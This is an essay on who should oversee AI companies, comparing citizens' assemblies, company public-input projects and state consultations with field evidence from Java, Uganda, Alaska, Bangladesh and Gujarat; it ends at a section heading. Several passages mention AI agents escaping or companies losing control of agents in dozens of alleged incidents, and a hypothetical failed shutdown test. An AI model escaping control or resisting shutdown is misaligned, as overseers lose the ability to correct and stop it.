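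Suppose an organiser wants 40 members from a region where 40% of adults have a degree. It sends 10,000 letters, and 4,000 of them reach graduates. If 5% of the graduates and 2% of the others volunteer, the pool contains 200 graduates and 120 non-graduates. A simple draw would give graduates about 25 of the 40 seats. The organiser therefore sets aside 16 seats for graduates and 24 for non-graduates. A graduate in the pool then has an 8% chance of a seat, and a non-graduate 20%. Across everyone who received a letter, however, the average chance is 0.4% in both groups.

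Real assemblies have quotas for several traits at once, which makes the draw harder. If half the seats go to women and half to people over 50, an assembly could meet both quotas even if all the women were under 50 and all the men were over 50. Software can find combinations of volunteers that satisfy every quota, then choose one by a lottery that keeps volunteers' chances as equal as possible. Near-equal chances also give volunteers little reason to lie about themselves, since a different answer would barely improve their odds. Flanigan and Volić report that organisers used one free tool, Panelot, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

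Quotas cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. In the example, 2% of the non-graduates volunteered. If those volunteers were unusually worried about AI, the 24 people drawn from them to fill the non-graduate seats would probably be too.

Questioning speakers and talking in small groups can make the members' judgement better informed than the answers to an opinion poll, but only if the organisers choose speakers who disagree and give quiet members time to talk. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that assemblies typically reach high levels of agreement. That may mean the members found common ground, or that people with unpopular views gave up.

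Nobody chose the 40 members, so a defender of assemblies must still argue that people can have the right to decide without being chosen as representatives. The usual argument is that an equal chance of serving can replace an equal vote, as on a jury. But a jury gets its power from a law, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. An assembly disbands after it reports, so voters have nobody to punish for a bad decision.

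Ireland addressed this problem by following a citizens' assembly with a referendum. The assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly did the careful study that a whole electorate cannot do, and the referendum gave the result an authority that the assembly lacked. Most questions about AI are too small or too frequent for a referendum, but a legislature could vote on an assembly's recommendations instead.

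### What AI companies have tried

Several AI companies have asked the public for advice, mostly about how their products should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. Participants could vote on proposed rules or add their own through an online platform called Polis.

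The organisers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) found that this model was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and equally good at its tasks. Lower bias is a reason to use the public's rules, but it would be just as good a reason if experts had written them.

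Anthropic did not make public drafting its normal practice. Landemore, a political theorist who works on citizens' assemblies, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team produced the new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The team consulted a few outside experts and the model itself, but not the public. Landemore wants Anthropic to open the next revision to its users.

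OpenAI's programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, also began in 2023. It paid 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says the results fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta has gone furthest in getting people to talk to one another. In 2022, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to have nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality products in small online groups. In two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, over 1,000 people from several countries discussed generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she does not name a rule that Meta changed because of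 them.

Companies can reach even more people with surveys. Landemore reports that in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% of whom feared job losses from AI. A company can learn from such surveys what worries people, but it still decides what to do about it.

### Advice and power

Advising on a chatbot's behaviour gives the public very little power over the company that makes it. Suppose an assembly recommends that a chatbot never flatter its users, and the developer follows the advice exactly. The developer can still release its next model before the safety tests are complete, because the assembly has no say over releases.

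Companies may prefer participation they can organise themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that AI laboratories have funded research inspired by random selection and deliberation. Unlike a trade union or a legislature, an assembly that a company convenes has to stop when the company stops paying. The research may still be good, but it is likely to deal more with consulting users than with restraining employers or owners.

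In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving randomly chosen citizens real influence. A council of 100 Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public. Public submissions would need 100,000 signatures. The federal government would then buy AI only from developers that had trained their models on one of the three.

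A developer could refuse and lose the contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, because private customers might start to demand the same standard. The council would still depend on the government. Officials and industry experts would write its training materials, a federal testing centre would assess the candidates, and the scheme would lose its force if the government bought from developers that ignored the council's choices. The council would control only a model's principles, so a developer with an approved constitution could still be careless about security.

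### Who sets the agenda?

The Swiss survey was the first stage of a citizens' assembly on AI, and that assembly shows how much an organiser can influence. The EPFL AI Center sent 7,000 letters. Only 177 people, about one in 40, were willing and available to attend for four days, and 40 of them took part in November 2025.

The lottery reduced some of the bias among the volunteers. University graduates made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. People on the political right were harder to recruit. They made up 11% of respondents who answered the survey's politics question, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly. In an assembly of 40, 8% is three people, so one more or one fewer would have changed the figure by 2.5 percentage points.

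Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, who helped organise the assembly, gave the introductory talk and was one of the main experts on the second day. Two members of parliament and a speaker from CH++, another Swiss organisation, also took part. The assembly's members chose the issues themselves, narrowing eight groups of topics to five, and wrote 20 proposals. In one, they called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient.

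This does not prove that the organisers steered the result. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and a Swiss citizen might well want to support Swiss universities without any prompting. Members also left with a more favourable view of AI, perhaps because they had learned more about it, or because they had learned from people who work on it. An outside organiser and some speakers who strongly opposed AI would have made it easier to tell.

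The assembly's other proposals included a federal office for AI, legislation and an independent audit body to check ethical compliance. So a citizen-led body asked for more state regulation. But the EPFL AI Center describes the proposals only as a working basis to inform public and political debate.

A larger European assembly has similarly modest powers. Around 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries met for three sessions over three months to discuss democracy, with AI among the topics. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

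Abiri suggests stronger conditions. The selection must be credible, the evidence and proceedings must be public, and the institution that receives the recommendations must adopt them or explain why it will not. Elected officials could still reject bad advice, but they could not ignore it. East Belgium has addressed the agenda too, with a permanent citizens' council that can choose its own topics.

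### Time and technical detail

Citizens' assemblies are slow. The Global Citizens' Assembly held the first stage of its lottery in September 2025. Its members met online for 42 hours between January and March 2026, according to Democracy Without Borders. By comparison, METR's inquiry came out about five weeks after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in. An assembly that started on the day of the admission would probably still have been looking for members at that point.

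They also take a lot of labour. The organisers pay 105 members for 42 hours each, or 4,410 hours in total, and facilitators, note-takers, translators and local hosts add to the cost. Organisers can afford that for a big question every year or two, but not for every new model.

Technical difficulty limits some tasks more than others. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that assemblies are good at deciding which risks are acceptable and at judging afterwards whether an institution behaved properly. It considers them badly suited to working out why an AI agent escaped, because that requires specialists and perhaps secret information. For emergencies, the post suggests that an assembly decide in advance what officials may do.

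That division of labour makes sense, though values and facts are not always easy to separate. An assembly might accept a small risk because an expert told it that the company could shut the model down at any time. If the shutdown fails in a later test, somebody has to notice that the assembly's reasoning no longer holds and call the members back. An evaluator could do this if the assembly had listed the facts its decision depended on.

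### A global assembly

People worldwide use the same few AI models, and no national assembly can speak for all of them. One proposal is a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, in which citizens chosen by lot would define safety standards and ethical limits. Its sponsor also wants binding rules, public shares in AI companies and a wider distribution of their profits, according to One Project's *Democratic AI to serve the public*. An assembly could recommend all of this, but governments would have to pass laws to make companies comply.

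The Global Citizens' Assembly shows what selecting such a body involves. According to its own account, *The Civic Assembly*, an algorithm picked random points on a map, using population data to give people nearly equal chances of selection and limiting the number of members from each country and region. Local partners looked for candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose 105 of them. The members came from more than 60 countries and issued 22 calls to action on food and climate. DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) reported plans for discussions on AI later in the year.

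A global assembly with 105 seats has one member for every 78 million people. If seats were allocated by population alone, a country of 10 million would have about a one in eight chance of getting one. An assembly this small can include a wide range of experiences, but most countries will have no member, and their governments may not accept its conclusions.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) think a global assembly could help companies and countries slow down together. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter would prefer the stag, and settles for a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

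Suppose slowing down is worth 10 to a company if its four rivals also slow down, and nothing if any of them races. Racing is worth 6 whatever they do. If the company thinks each rival independently has an 85% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is 52%, so slowing down is worth 5.2 on average and the company races. A little more trust can change every company's decision, because at 90% for each rival the chance rises to 66% and slowing down is worth 6.6.

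Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators alone cannot provide this trust if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds. They want an assembly that is independent of both companies and governments. It would still rely on evaluators to detect cheating, because its members could not inspect a data centre themselves.

The larger doubt is whether companies are playing a stag hunt. In the earlier example of the eight-week audit, the fifth company did best by releasing its model while the others waited. Assuring it that its rivals would wait would only have made refusing more attractive. If real developers value a lead that much, they need a penalty for racing, which an assembly cannot impose.

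Landemore also has a faster plan, in which AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people about a global constitution for AI. Online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would correct the first draft. She accepts that chatbot users are not representative and that AI models may distort what people tell them. Agenda control is also a problem, because the companies would own the system used to ask the public how to restrain them. The later stages would help, but the first draft could still determine which questions people later discussed.

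### Do states meet the same standard?

Elected governments can answer the objection much better than most civic bodies can. Voters choose legislators, who pass laws and create agencies to enforce them. Chief Justice Roberts relied on this chain from voters to agencies to defend the president's power to dismiss regulators. An attorney general who sues OpenAI can cite a statute and, in many American states, was also elected.

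But elections give officials little guidance on AI, so governments also hold consultations. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three in *Lost in Translation*. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI in 2023, and the United States received 326 in 2024 on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Colombia received 73 on its plan for adopting AI ethically. The American total is about one response per million people.

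The people who replied were not a cross-section of the public. Academics sent 42 of Colombia's 73 responses, and civil society organisations sent three. Firms sent 24% of Australia's published submissions, and non-profits sent 14%. Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, but they chose to take part, so they may have had unusually strong views.

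Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments had publicised its consultation widely or responded well to what people told it. Officials can reasonably reject the views of 326 volunteers, because officials also represent the millions who did not write in. Always following the comments would give more influence to people with time to write them. But officials should still explain what they did with the comments. By Abiri's conditions for credible public participation, these consultations did worse than a well-run assembly, even though the governments running them had far more right to decide.

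States can also seem more accountable than they are when they use AI themselves. Gaikwad and colleagues found that North Carolina agencies must keep track of their AI systems and are supposed to notify people whom those systems may affect, but residents have no right to enforce the notice rule. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept appeals and human oversight. Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which published plans win the public's trust before anyone can challenge a decision.

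A regulator's mandate also comes only from voters in its own country. An American regulator has no mandate from people in Kenya or Brazil, although its decisions may determine whether an unsafe model reaches them. This is a serious failure under Grant and Keohane's participation model, but not under their delegation model, since those people gave the regulator no power.

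## How have citizens and states compared as overseers in other fields?

An overseer that voters have authorized to act may still do the job badly. AI oversight is too new to show whether citizens or states do it better, but other fields offer some evidence. An economist has tested government auditors against villagers, and citizens' groups have spent years monitoring an oil terminal and more than a thousand garment factories. How well the citizens did depended largely on what they could see for themselves, what they could compel and who supported them.

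### Village roads in Indonesia

The closest thing to a direct test took place in 608 villages on Java in 2003 and 2004. Each village had won a grant, typically about $8,800, and was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for gravel that never arrived or for work done by volunteers. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether government audits or more involvement by villagers would do more to prevent this theft.

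Olken first needed to know how much money went missing. Once a road was finished, engineers dug ten holes in it and measured the layers to estimate how much material the team had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Olken then compared the road's estimated cost with what the team said it had spent. Some material is always lost, such as sand that blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads with known amounts of material to measure the normal loss. On average, about 24% of the spending was missing.

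For the audits, Olken told villages in randomly chosen subdistricts, before building began, that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project. Villages elsewhere had about a 4% chance of an audit. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

The villagers already had some formal power, because a public meeting had to approve the team's accounts before it received the second and third of its three grant instalments. But only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came, and most of those who did belonged to the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head decided whom to invite. In some villages, again chosen at random, Olken had 300 or 500 extra invitations handed out before each meeting. In others, an anonymous comment form came with each invitation, and a researcher read a summary of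 the replies aloud at the meeting.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of spending that was missing, first for villages without the measure and then for villages with it.

| Measure | Main road costs | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government audit | 27.7 → 19.2 | 24.0 → 16.2 | 31.2 → 23.1 |
| Invitations | 25.2 → 23.0 | 20.9 → 22.1 | 36.9 → 18.0 |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2 → 22.8 | 20.9 → 18.0 | 36.9 → 26.7 |

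The audits cut the missing share by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. Five of Olken's six main estimates lie between 7.6 and 9.1 points, and the sixth is 4.8. The invitations drew about 15 more people to each meeting, but overall losses fell by only two or three points, which could easily have been chance. Olken estimates that each audit cost $335 and reduced what officials took by $468.

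This is good evidence for state oversight, especially since the auditors worked in a country where officials often took bribes. But the auditors also needed the public. They found something wrong in 90% of the villages, mostly missing receipts and ignored procedures, which would rarely have convinced a court, and village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. Village heads had more reason to fear the voters, who could punish them after the findings were read out at the meeting. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years.

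The audits also had limits. Almost a fifth of the spending was still missing in audited villages. The auditors did not check who had been hired, and relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work in audited villages than in others. Olken says the relatives may have been more reliable workers, but thinks it more likely that officials had switched to favouritism that nobody was checking.

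### Wages and gravel

Where villages received only the invitations, residents halved missing labour costs but did not reduce missing materials. Materials made up most of the cost of a road, so the total amount missing barely changed.

Olken argues that people turned up to protect their own money. If villagers discover $500 of missing gravel and make the team replace it, the whole village gets a better road, but the benefit is only 20 cents for each of the 2,500 adults, so each can leave the complaint to somebody else. A labourer who discovers that the team has billed for work it never paid him for may recover $20, which gives him a good reason to go to the meeting and argue.

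Two findings count against another possible explanation, that villagers knew what they had earned but could not tell how much gravel was in the road. When surveyors asked villagers how corrupt the project was, their suspicions matched the overcharging for materials but were almost unrelated to the missing wages. The invitations also did less to protect wages where more of the workers came from outside the village and so could not attend the meetings. Olken treats both findings as only suggestive.

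The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. In villages where schoolchildren took them home, 17.9% of spending was missing, compared with 25.2% in villages with neither invitations nor forms. In villages where neighbourhood heads distributed them, 27.8% was missing. The heads seem to have given the forms to their supporters, because those forms came back with more favourable comments about projects that were losing more money.

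*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which shares its main title with Olken's paper, reanalyses his data and takes a more favourable view of the villagers. Invitations and comment forms substantially reduced losses in villages where no audit was coming, but not in villages where one was. According to the summary in The Living Library, people in audited villages were less likely to attend, speak up or act on a problem, presumably because they thought the government was taking care of it. This result is less certain than Olken's main finding because splitting the villages leaves fewer in each group. If it is right, citizens matter most when nobody else is checking, which is obscured by the small average effect across all villages.

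Villagers in Java could see the road and knew what they had been paid. They could refuse to approve the accounts, but they rarely did anything that serious. They agreed on a step such as replacing a supplier, demanding money back or asking for an audit at only 3% of meetings. The agency backing them normally visited about one village in 25.

### Clinics in Uganda

Olken suspected that citizens would be better at monitoring services they use themselves, such as medical care. The most encouraging evidence for this came from rural Uganda. In *Power to the People* (2009), the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 government clinics and about 5,000 nearby households. At half the clinics, chosen at random, local organisations gave villagers a report card that compared their clinic with others and with national standards. The villagers and clinic staff then met to agree on a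 plan, and met again six months later to review it.

After a year, deaths among children under five were 33% lower in the communities with report cards than in the others. Staff were absent less often, patients waited less, and more people used the clinics. These are large effects for a few meetings, and they helped make community monitoring popular with aid agencies.

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, reran the analysis and got the same figures. They thought the evidence on staff behaviour and clinic use was sound. But some of the local organisations were already working in the area before the trial, and adjusting for this made the effect on child deaths smaller and statistically weaker. They also found that children near the treated clinics had been more likely to be vaccinated from the start, so the meetings may not have caused the higher vaccination rates.

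Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, returned to the 50 clinics more than four years after the programme began. Deaths of children under five were still 23% lower. They had also tried a cheaper version at 13 of another 25 clinics, with the same sort of meetings but no report cards on how the clinic was doing. It hardly changed the staff's behaviour and had no detectable effect on deaths, though the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large fall. Villagers and staff without report cards mostly agreed to ask somebody else for more money and supplies, while those who had them discussed absent nurses, opening hours and waiting times, which they could change themselves.

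### The larger trial

In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tried to repeat the original programme on a larger scale. They followed 7,288 households around 187 Ugandan clinics, about half of which received report cards, meetings and joint plans from 2014. Facilitators returned every six months.

After 20 months, the treated clinics were slightly better. Patients were 1.5 percentage points more likely to have had privacy during an examination and 2.3 points more likely to have heard their diagnosis clearly explained. The clinics were also 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important drugs. A combined index of treatment quality rose by 0.07 standard deviations, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. Child deaths did not fall, and people did not use the clinics more.

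Villagers did not monitor the staff any more closely either, so the small improvements seem to have come from the staff's reaction to the programme rather than from public pressure. The gain in treatment quality was nearly twice as large where local government health officials attended the meetings. The officials chose which meetings to attend, so those clinics may have differed in other ways. But the larger gain may also reflect the officials' power to discipline nurses, which villagers lacked.

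Raffler and colleagues suggest that the second trial found a much smaller effect than the first mainly because Uganda had become much healthier. About 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 2004, when the first trial began, compared with 59 in 2014. The children whose lives were easiest to save may no longer have been at risk. The programme did reduce child deaths in the parts of the later trial where they had been highest at the start. A similar programme also reduced child deaths in Sierra Leone, where conditions were even worse, but others in Tanzania and Indonesia had no measurable effect on health.

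Innovations for Poverty Action's *Bottom-up Accountability of Health Care Providers in Uganda* (2018) offers another explanation. Some of the people who ran the first programme already knew the communities, and villagers may have been more willing to act with someone they trusted. The organisation, which helped carry out the second trial, rules out poor implementation.

Chance may also have played a part. Only 25 clinics received the original programme, and small trials that find very large effects often overestimate them. The follow-up after four years makes a fluke less likely, but it covered the same clinics. The explanation about health conditions is the best supported of the three, although the researchers reached it by looking back over existing results.

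Raffler and colleagues also suggest why villagers put so little pressure on the staff. If a clinic has no malaria drugs, the nurse may have forgotten to order them or stolen them, or the government may never have sent them. Villagers can't tell which from a report card showing that drugs often run out. Even those who knew whom to blame had no way to penalize them. Villagers could see whether the nurse turned up and how long patients waited, but the local committee meant to represent them had no power over staff. District authorities could suspend or dismiss people, but supervisors rarely visited.

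### The oil terminal at Valdez

The trials in Java and Uganda were temporary and involved public services, but in Alaska citizens have monitored private companies since 1990. In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Congress concluded that complacency among both the oil industry and its government regulators was a root cause, according to *About the Council* by the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). The council is meant to prevent that complacency from returning.

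The council rests on a contract and a federal law. A group of citizens signed the contract in February 1990 with Alyeska, which operates the trans-Alaska pipeline and the terminal at Valdez. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. In a letter to an Alaskan senator, the Regional Citizens Advisory Committee (1990) described the group's formation as a joint effort with Alyeska, which had good reason to look cooperative in the year after the spill. The federal Oil Pollution Act, enacted that August, requires Alyeska to fund a citizens' group. According to PWSRCAC, the contract and the law give the council similar powers and duties because many of the people who set it up had also campaigned for the law.

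Alyeska paid $2 million a year at first, and the two sides renegotiate the amount every three years. The company could try to use those talks to punish criticism, but according to PWSRCAC's answers to common questions, the contract gives it essentially no control over the council's work and lets the council use other money for anything the contract doesn't cover. The Act also makes approval of the oil companies' spill plans depend on funding for citizen oversight. Alyeska cannot simply stop paying, unlike Meta, which can legally let its Oversight Board's money run out in 2028.

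The council has a better claim to speak for the people affected than most civic bodies do. Its members are local towns, Alaska Native organisations, fishing groups and others with a stake in the Sound, and they choose its directors. The Act also calls for a yearly government certificate, and in the first, reproduced in the U.S. Code, President George H. W. Bush confirmed that the council was "broadly representative of the communities and interests" in the area.

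Under the contract, the council has the same access to the terminal as government inspectors. It reviews the companies' plans for preventing and cleaning up spills. Since 1993 it has also tested mussels and sediment from the Sound for oil pollution, at a cost of about $150,000 in the 2025 budget year (PWSRCAC). Mussels absorb oil from the water whether or not anyone has reported a leak, so the council doesn't have to trust the company's records to check for oil pollution.

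The council has little power to compel anyone. According to PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring*, the law gives it only an advisory role and lets it sue only to enforce a contract. It could therefore go to court if Alyeska withheld its funding, but not if a tanker company ignored its advice. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, it has much of the information that tripartism requires and something like a seat at the negotiating table, but not the power to enforce. Its members can sometimes make up for this. The City of Valdez, a member, warned regulators against complacency in a legal filing on the terminal's spill plan, and adopted the council's comments as part of that filing.

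The council pushed for more powerful tugs to escort loaded tankers and for a radar that detects icebergs, and the Sound now has both. It also pressed for equipment to capture toxic vapours when tankers load. No tanker has since caused a spill there close to the scale of the 1989 one. However, federal law also required double hulls and tug escorts, and far fewer tankers sail now because Alaska produces much less oil. Most accounts of the council's achievements come from the council itself. It doesn't deserve all the credit, but the companies might not have bought better tugs as quickly without it.

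Even close attention cannot prevent every mistake. In December 2009, a tug that had been looking for ice hit Bligh Reef, where the Exxon Valdez had run aground, and spilled several thousand gallons of diesel.

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

The Bangladesh Accord bound companies by contract to act on what inspectors found, a power that the Alaskan council lacks. It followed the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, on 24 April 2013. More than 1,100 people died, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but factory managers ordered people back to work. Private auditors who had visited at least two of the factories inside had checked working conditions, not whether the building was structurally sound.

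Three weeks later, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with foreign clothing brands. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories with roughly two million workers. Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair. The Accord was only partly civic because the industry held half the votes, although the factories being inspected had no vote.

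Suppose an engineer who works for the Accord, not for the owner or a brand, finds that a factory's columns are too weak for the machines on its upper floors. If people are in immediate danger, the workers leave, with pay, while the owner removes the machines. Otherwise the owner agrees to a repair plan with deadlines, which the Accord publishes along with the inspection report. The brands that buy from the factory must make sure it can afford the work, for example through loans or better prices. If the owner refuses to do the work, every brand in the agreement must stop buying from him.

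Repairs took longer than planned, and most factories missed deadlines. By the end of its first term in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in the first inspections. The government, with help from the International Labour Organization, was responsible for about 1,500 other factories, where repairs went much more slowly. Comparing civic and state oversight on these results is unfair because many of the government's factories were small and had no large foreign customer to help pay for repairs or threaten to withdraw orders.

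The unions could also act against a brand that broke the agreement. A complaint went first to the committee, and either side could then take it to arbitrators, whose decision a court in the brand's own country could enforce. In 2016, IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. Few civic bodies have ever made a large company pay anything. However, the arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the agreement, and the names of both remain secret, which limits what other brands could learn from the cases.

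The Accord was less secure against the state. Factory owners complained that foreigners had taken over a job that belonged to the Bangladeshi government, and many officials agreed. One owner, whose factory the Accord had barred from supplying its brands, went to court, and judges ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close by the end of November 2018. After several extensions, the two sides agreed on a handover, and in June 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Its board included factory owners as well as brands and unions. The brands and unions signed a new binding agreement in 2021, but factory owners now had a say in how their own factories were inspected.

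The officials had a point, because no Bangladeshi voter had chosen the brands or the foreign union leaders. But the state had failed to stop Rana Plaza's owner from adding floors illegally, and the workers had more at stake than anybody else. They could see cracks and locked exits, and the engineers could tell them about hidden dangers. The agreement gave them the right to refuse unsafe work, and the brands' buying power and courts in Europe and North America backed them. A Bangladeshi judge could not overrule those courts, but he could close the office that the system depended on.

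### What carries over to AI

The trials give only indirect evidence about companies. They concerned village officials and government nurses, who had little money to resist oversight and had to face their critics in daily life. An AI company can hire lawyers, lobby for weaker rules and refuse to attend meetings. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did involve private firms, but it tested how to pay pollution auditors, not whether citizens or officials make better overseers.

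AI development is also much harder to inspect than road building. Olken's engineers could dig up a public road without relying on records kept by anyone who might have stolen from the project. Nobody can sample an AI model's training in this way, and even METR and Redwood Research had to start their inquiry at OpenAI with records that the company had selected. People can test a released model, but this reveals little about what happened during training or inside the company.

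Even with full access, an investigator needs to know what is normal. Olken built test roads so that he would not mistake ordinary waste for theft. No such baseline exists for AI agents. California alleges that OpenAI had more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but without comparable figures from a well-run company, it is hard to say how bad that is. A company that looks harder for incidents will find more, so a careless one may look safer. Report cards for AI companies would need a common way of counting incidents.

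AI models also change faster than roads or factory walls. The Ugandan villagers checked on their clinics' promises every six months, and Bangladeshi factories were still making repairs after five years. An AI company may replace a model several times in a year, so a citizens' body that meets twice a year would often discuss a system that nobody uses any more. It could still check whether the company has kept its promises about how it tests and monitors models, since those promises should outlast any one model.

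The difference between wages and gravel probably carries over to AI. A person whose account an AI company has closed, or whose medical records an AI agent has copied, has a strong reason to complain. The risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is more like the missing gravel, because everyone can leave the problem to someone else. Voluntary groups can still attract people who care about the public interest, as the campaigns over SB 53 showed. But the Javanese meetings give reason to doubt that many ordinary citizens will do this work merely because they are invited.

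Where the people affected live matters too. The Alaskan council brings together towns and fishing groups that share a coast and expect to be there for decades. An AI model's users are all over the world and mostly don't know one another. A data centre's neighbours can measure its noise and see its power lines, but they cannot tell what is being trained inside.

The Accord's method needs no local community, so it may be easier to copy. Large business customers could sign a contract with unions and consumer groups, promising to buy AI only from developers that admit independent inspectors and fix what the inspectors find. But a bank that dropped a leading AI developer would have far fewer alternatives than a clothing brand that dropped a factory. If every leading developer refused inspection, the bank would have to break its promise or use a weaker model. The threat of losing business would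 work best if at least one leading developer agreed to the terms and could win customers from the rest.

The trials also make it doubtful that publishing information is enough. Ugandan villagers with report cards could not discipline a nurse, and in the later trial they did not try. Audits in Java worked best where voters could soon remove the village head, but voters cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company. Someone who can penalize the company, such as a customer, a court or a regulator, has to act on the findings.

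Gonzalez and colleagues found that Javanese villagers paid less attention once they expected an audit. This did little harm because the audit was real. People may also stop asking questions about AI if they believe a regulator has it under control. A regulator with an impressive title but few inspectors could then leave the public less safe than no regulator would, although nobody has tested this with AI.

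## Who should appoint, pay and license the overseers?

An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the client. Most plans for overseeing AI companies rely on private auditors of some kind, so it matters who chooses them, who pays them and who can revoke their licenses. The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its smoke and waste water, and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

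The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report. But factories paid around $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

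Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. About half, which they picked at random, kept the old system. They made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever they reported.
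- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The engineers also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously, almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was obeying the law.

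The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly when the researchers assigned it than when a factory hired it. So the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. The effect was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten, and it saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

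Higher pay cannot explain the results by itself. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more than skipping it, but the fee rose by only about $420. Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they cannot measure what each one contributed, but they argue that each needed the others. For example, if a factory can still choose its auditor, repeating some of the readings gives only weak protection, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. An auditor with a guaranteed client may still skip the tests if the fee is too small.

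Some of this would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but an AI company may have changed its model by then. Many of an AI auditor's conclusions are also judgements with no single correct answer. A lottery also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but probably only a handful of AI evaluators could examine a frontier AI company in depth.

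### Repeat business

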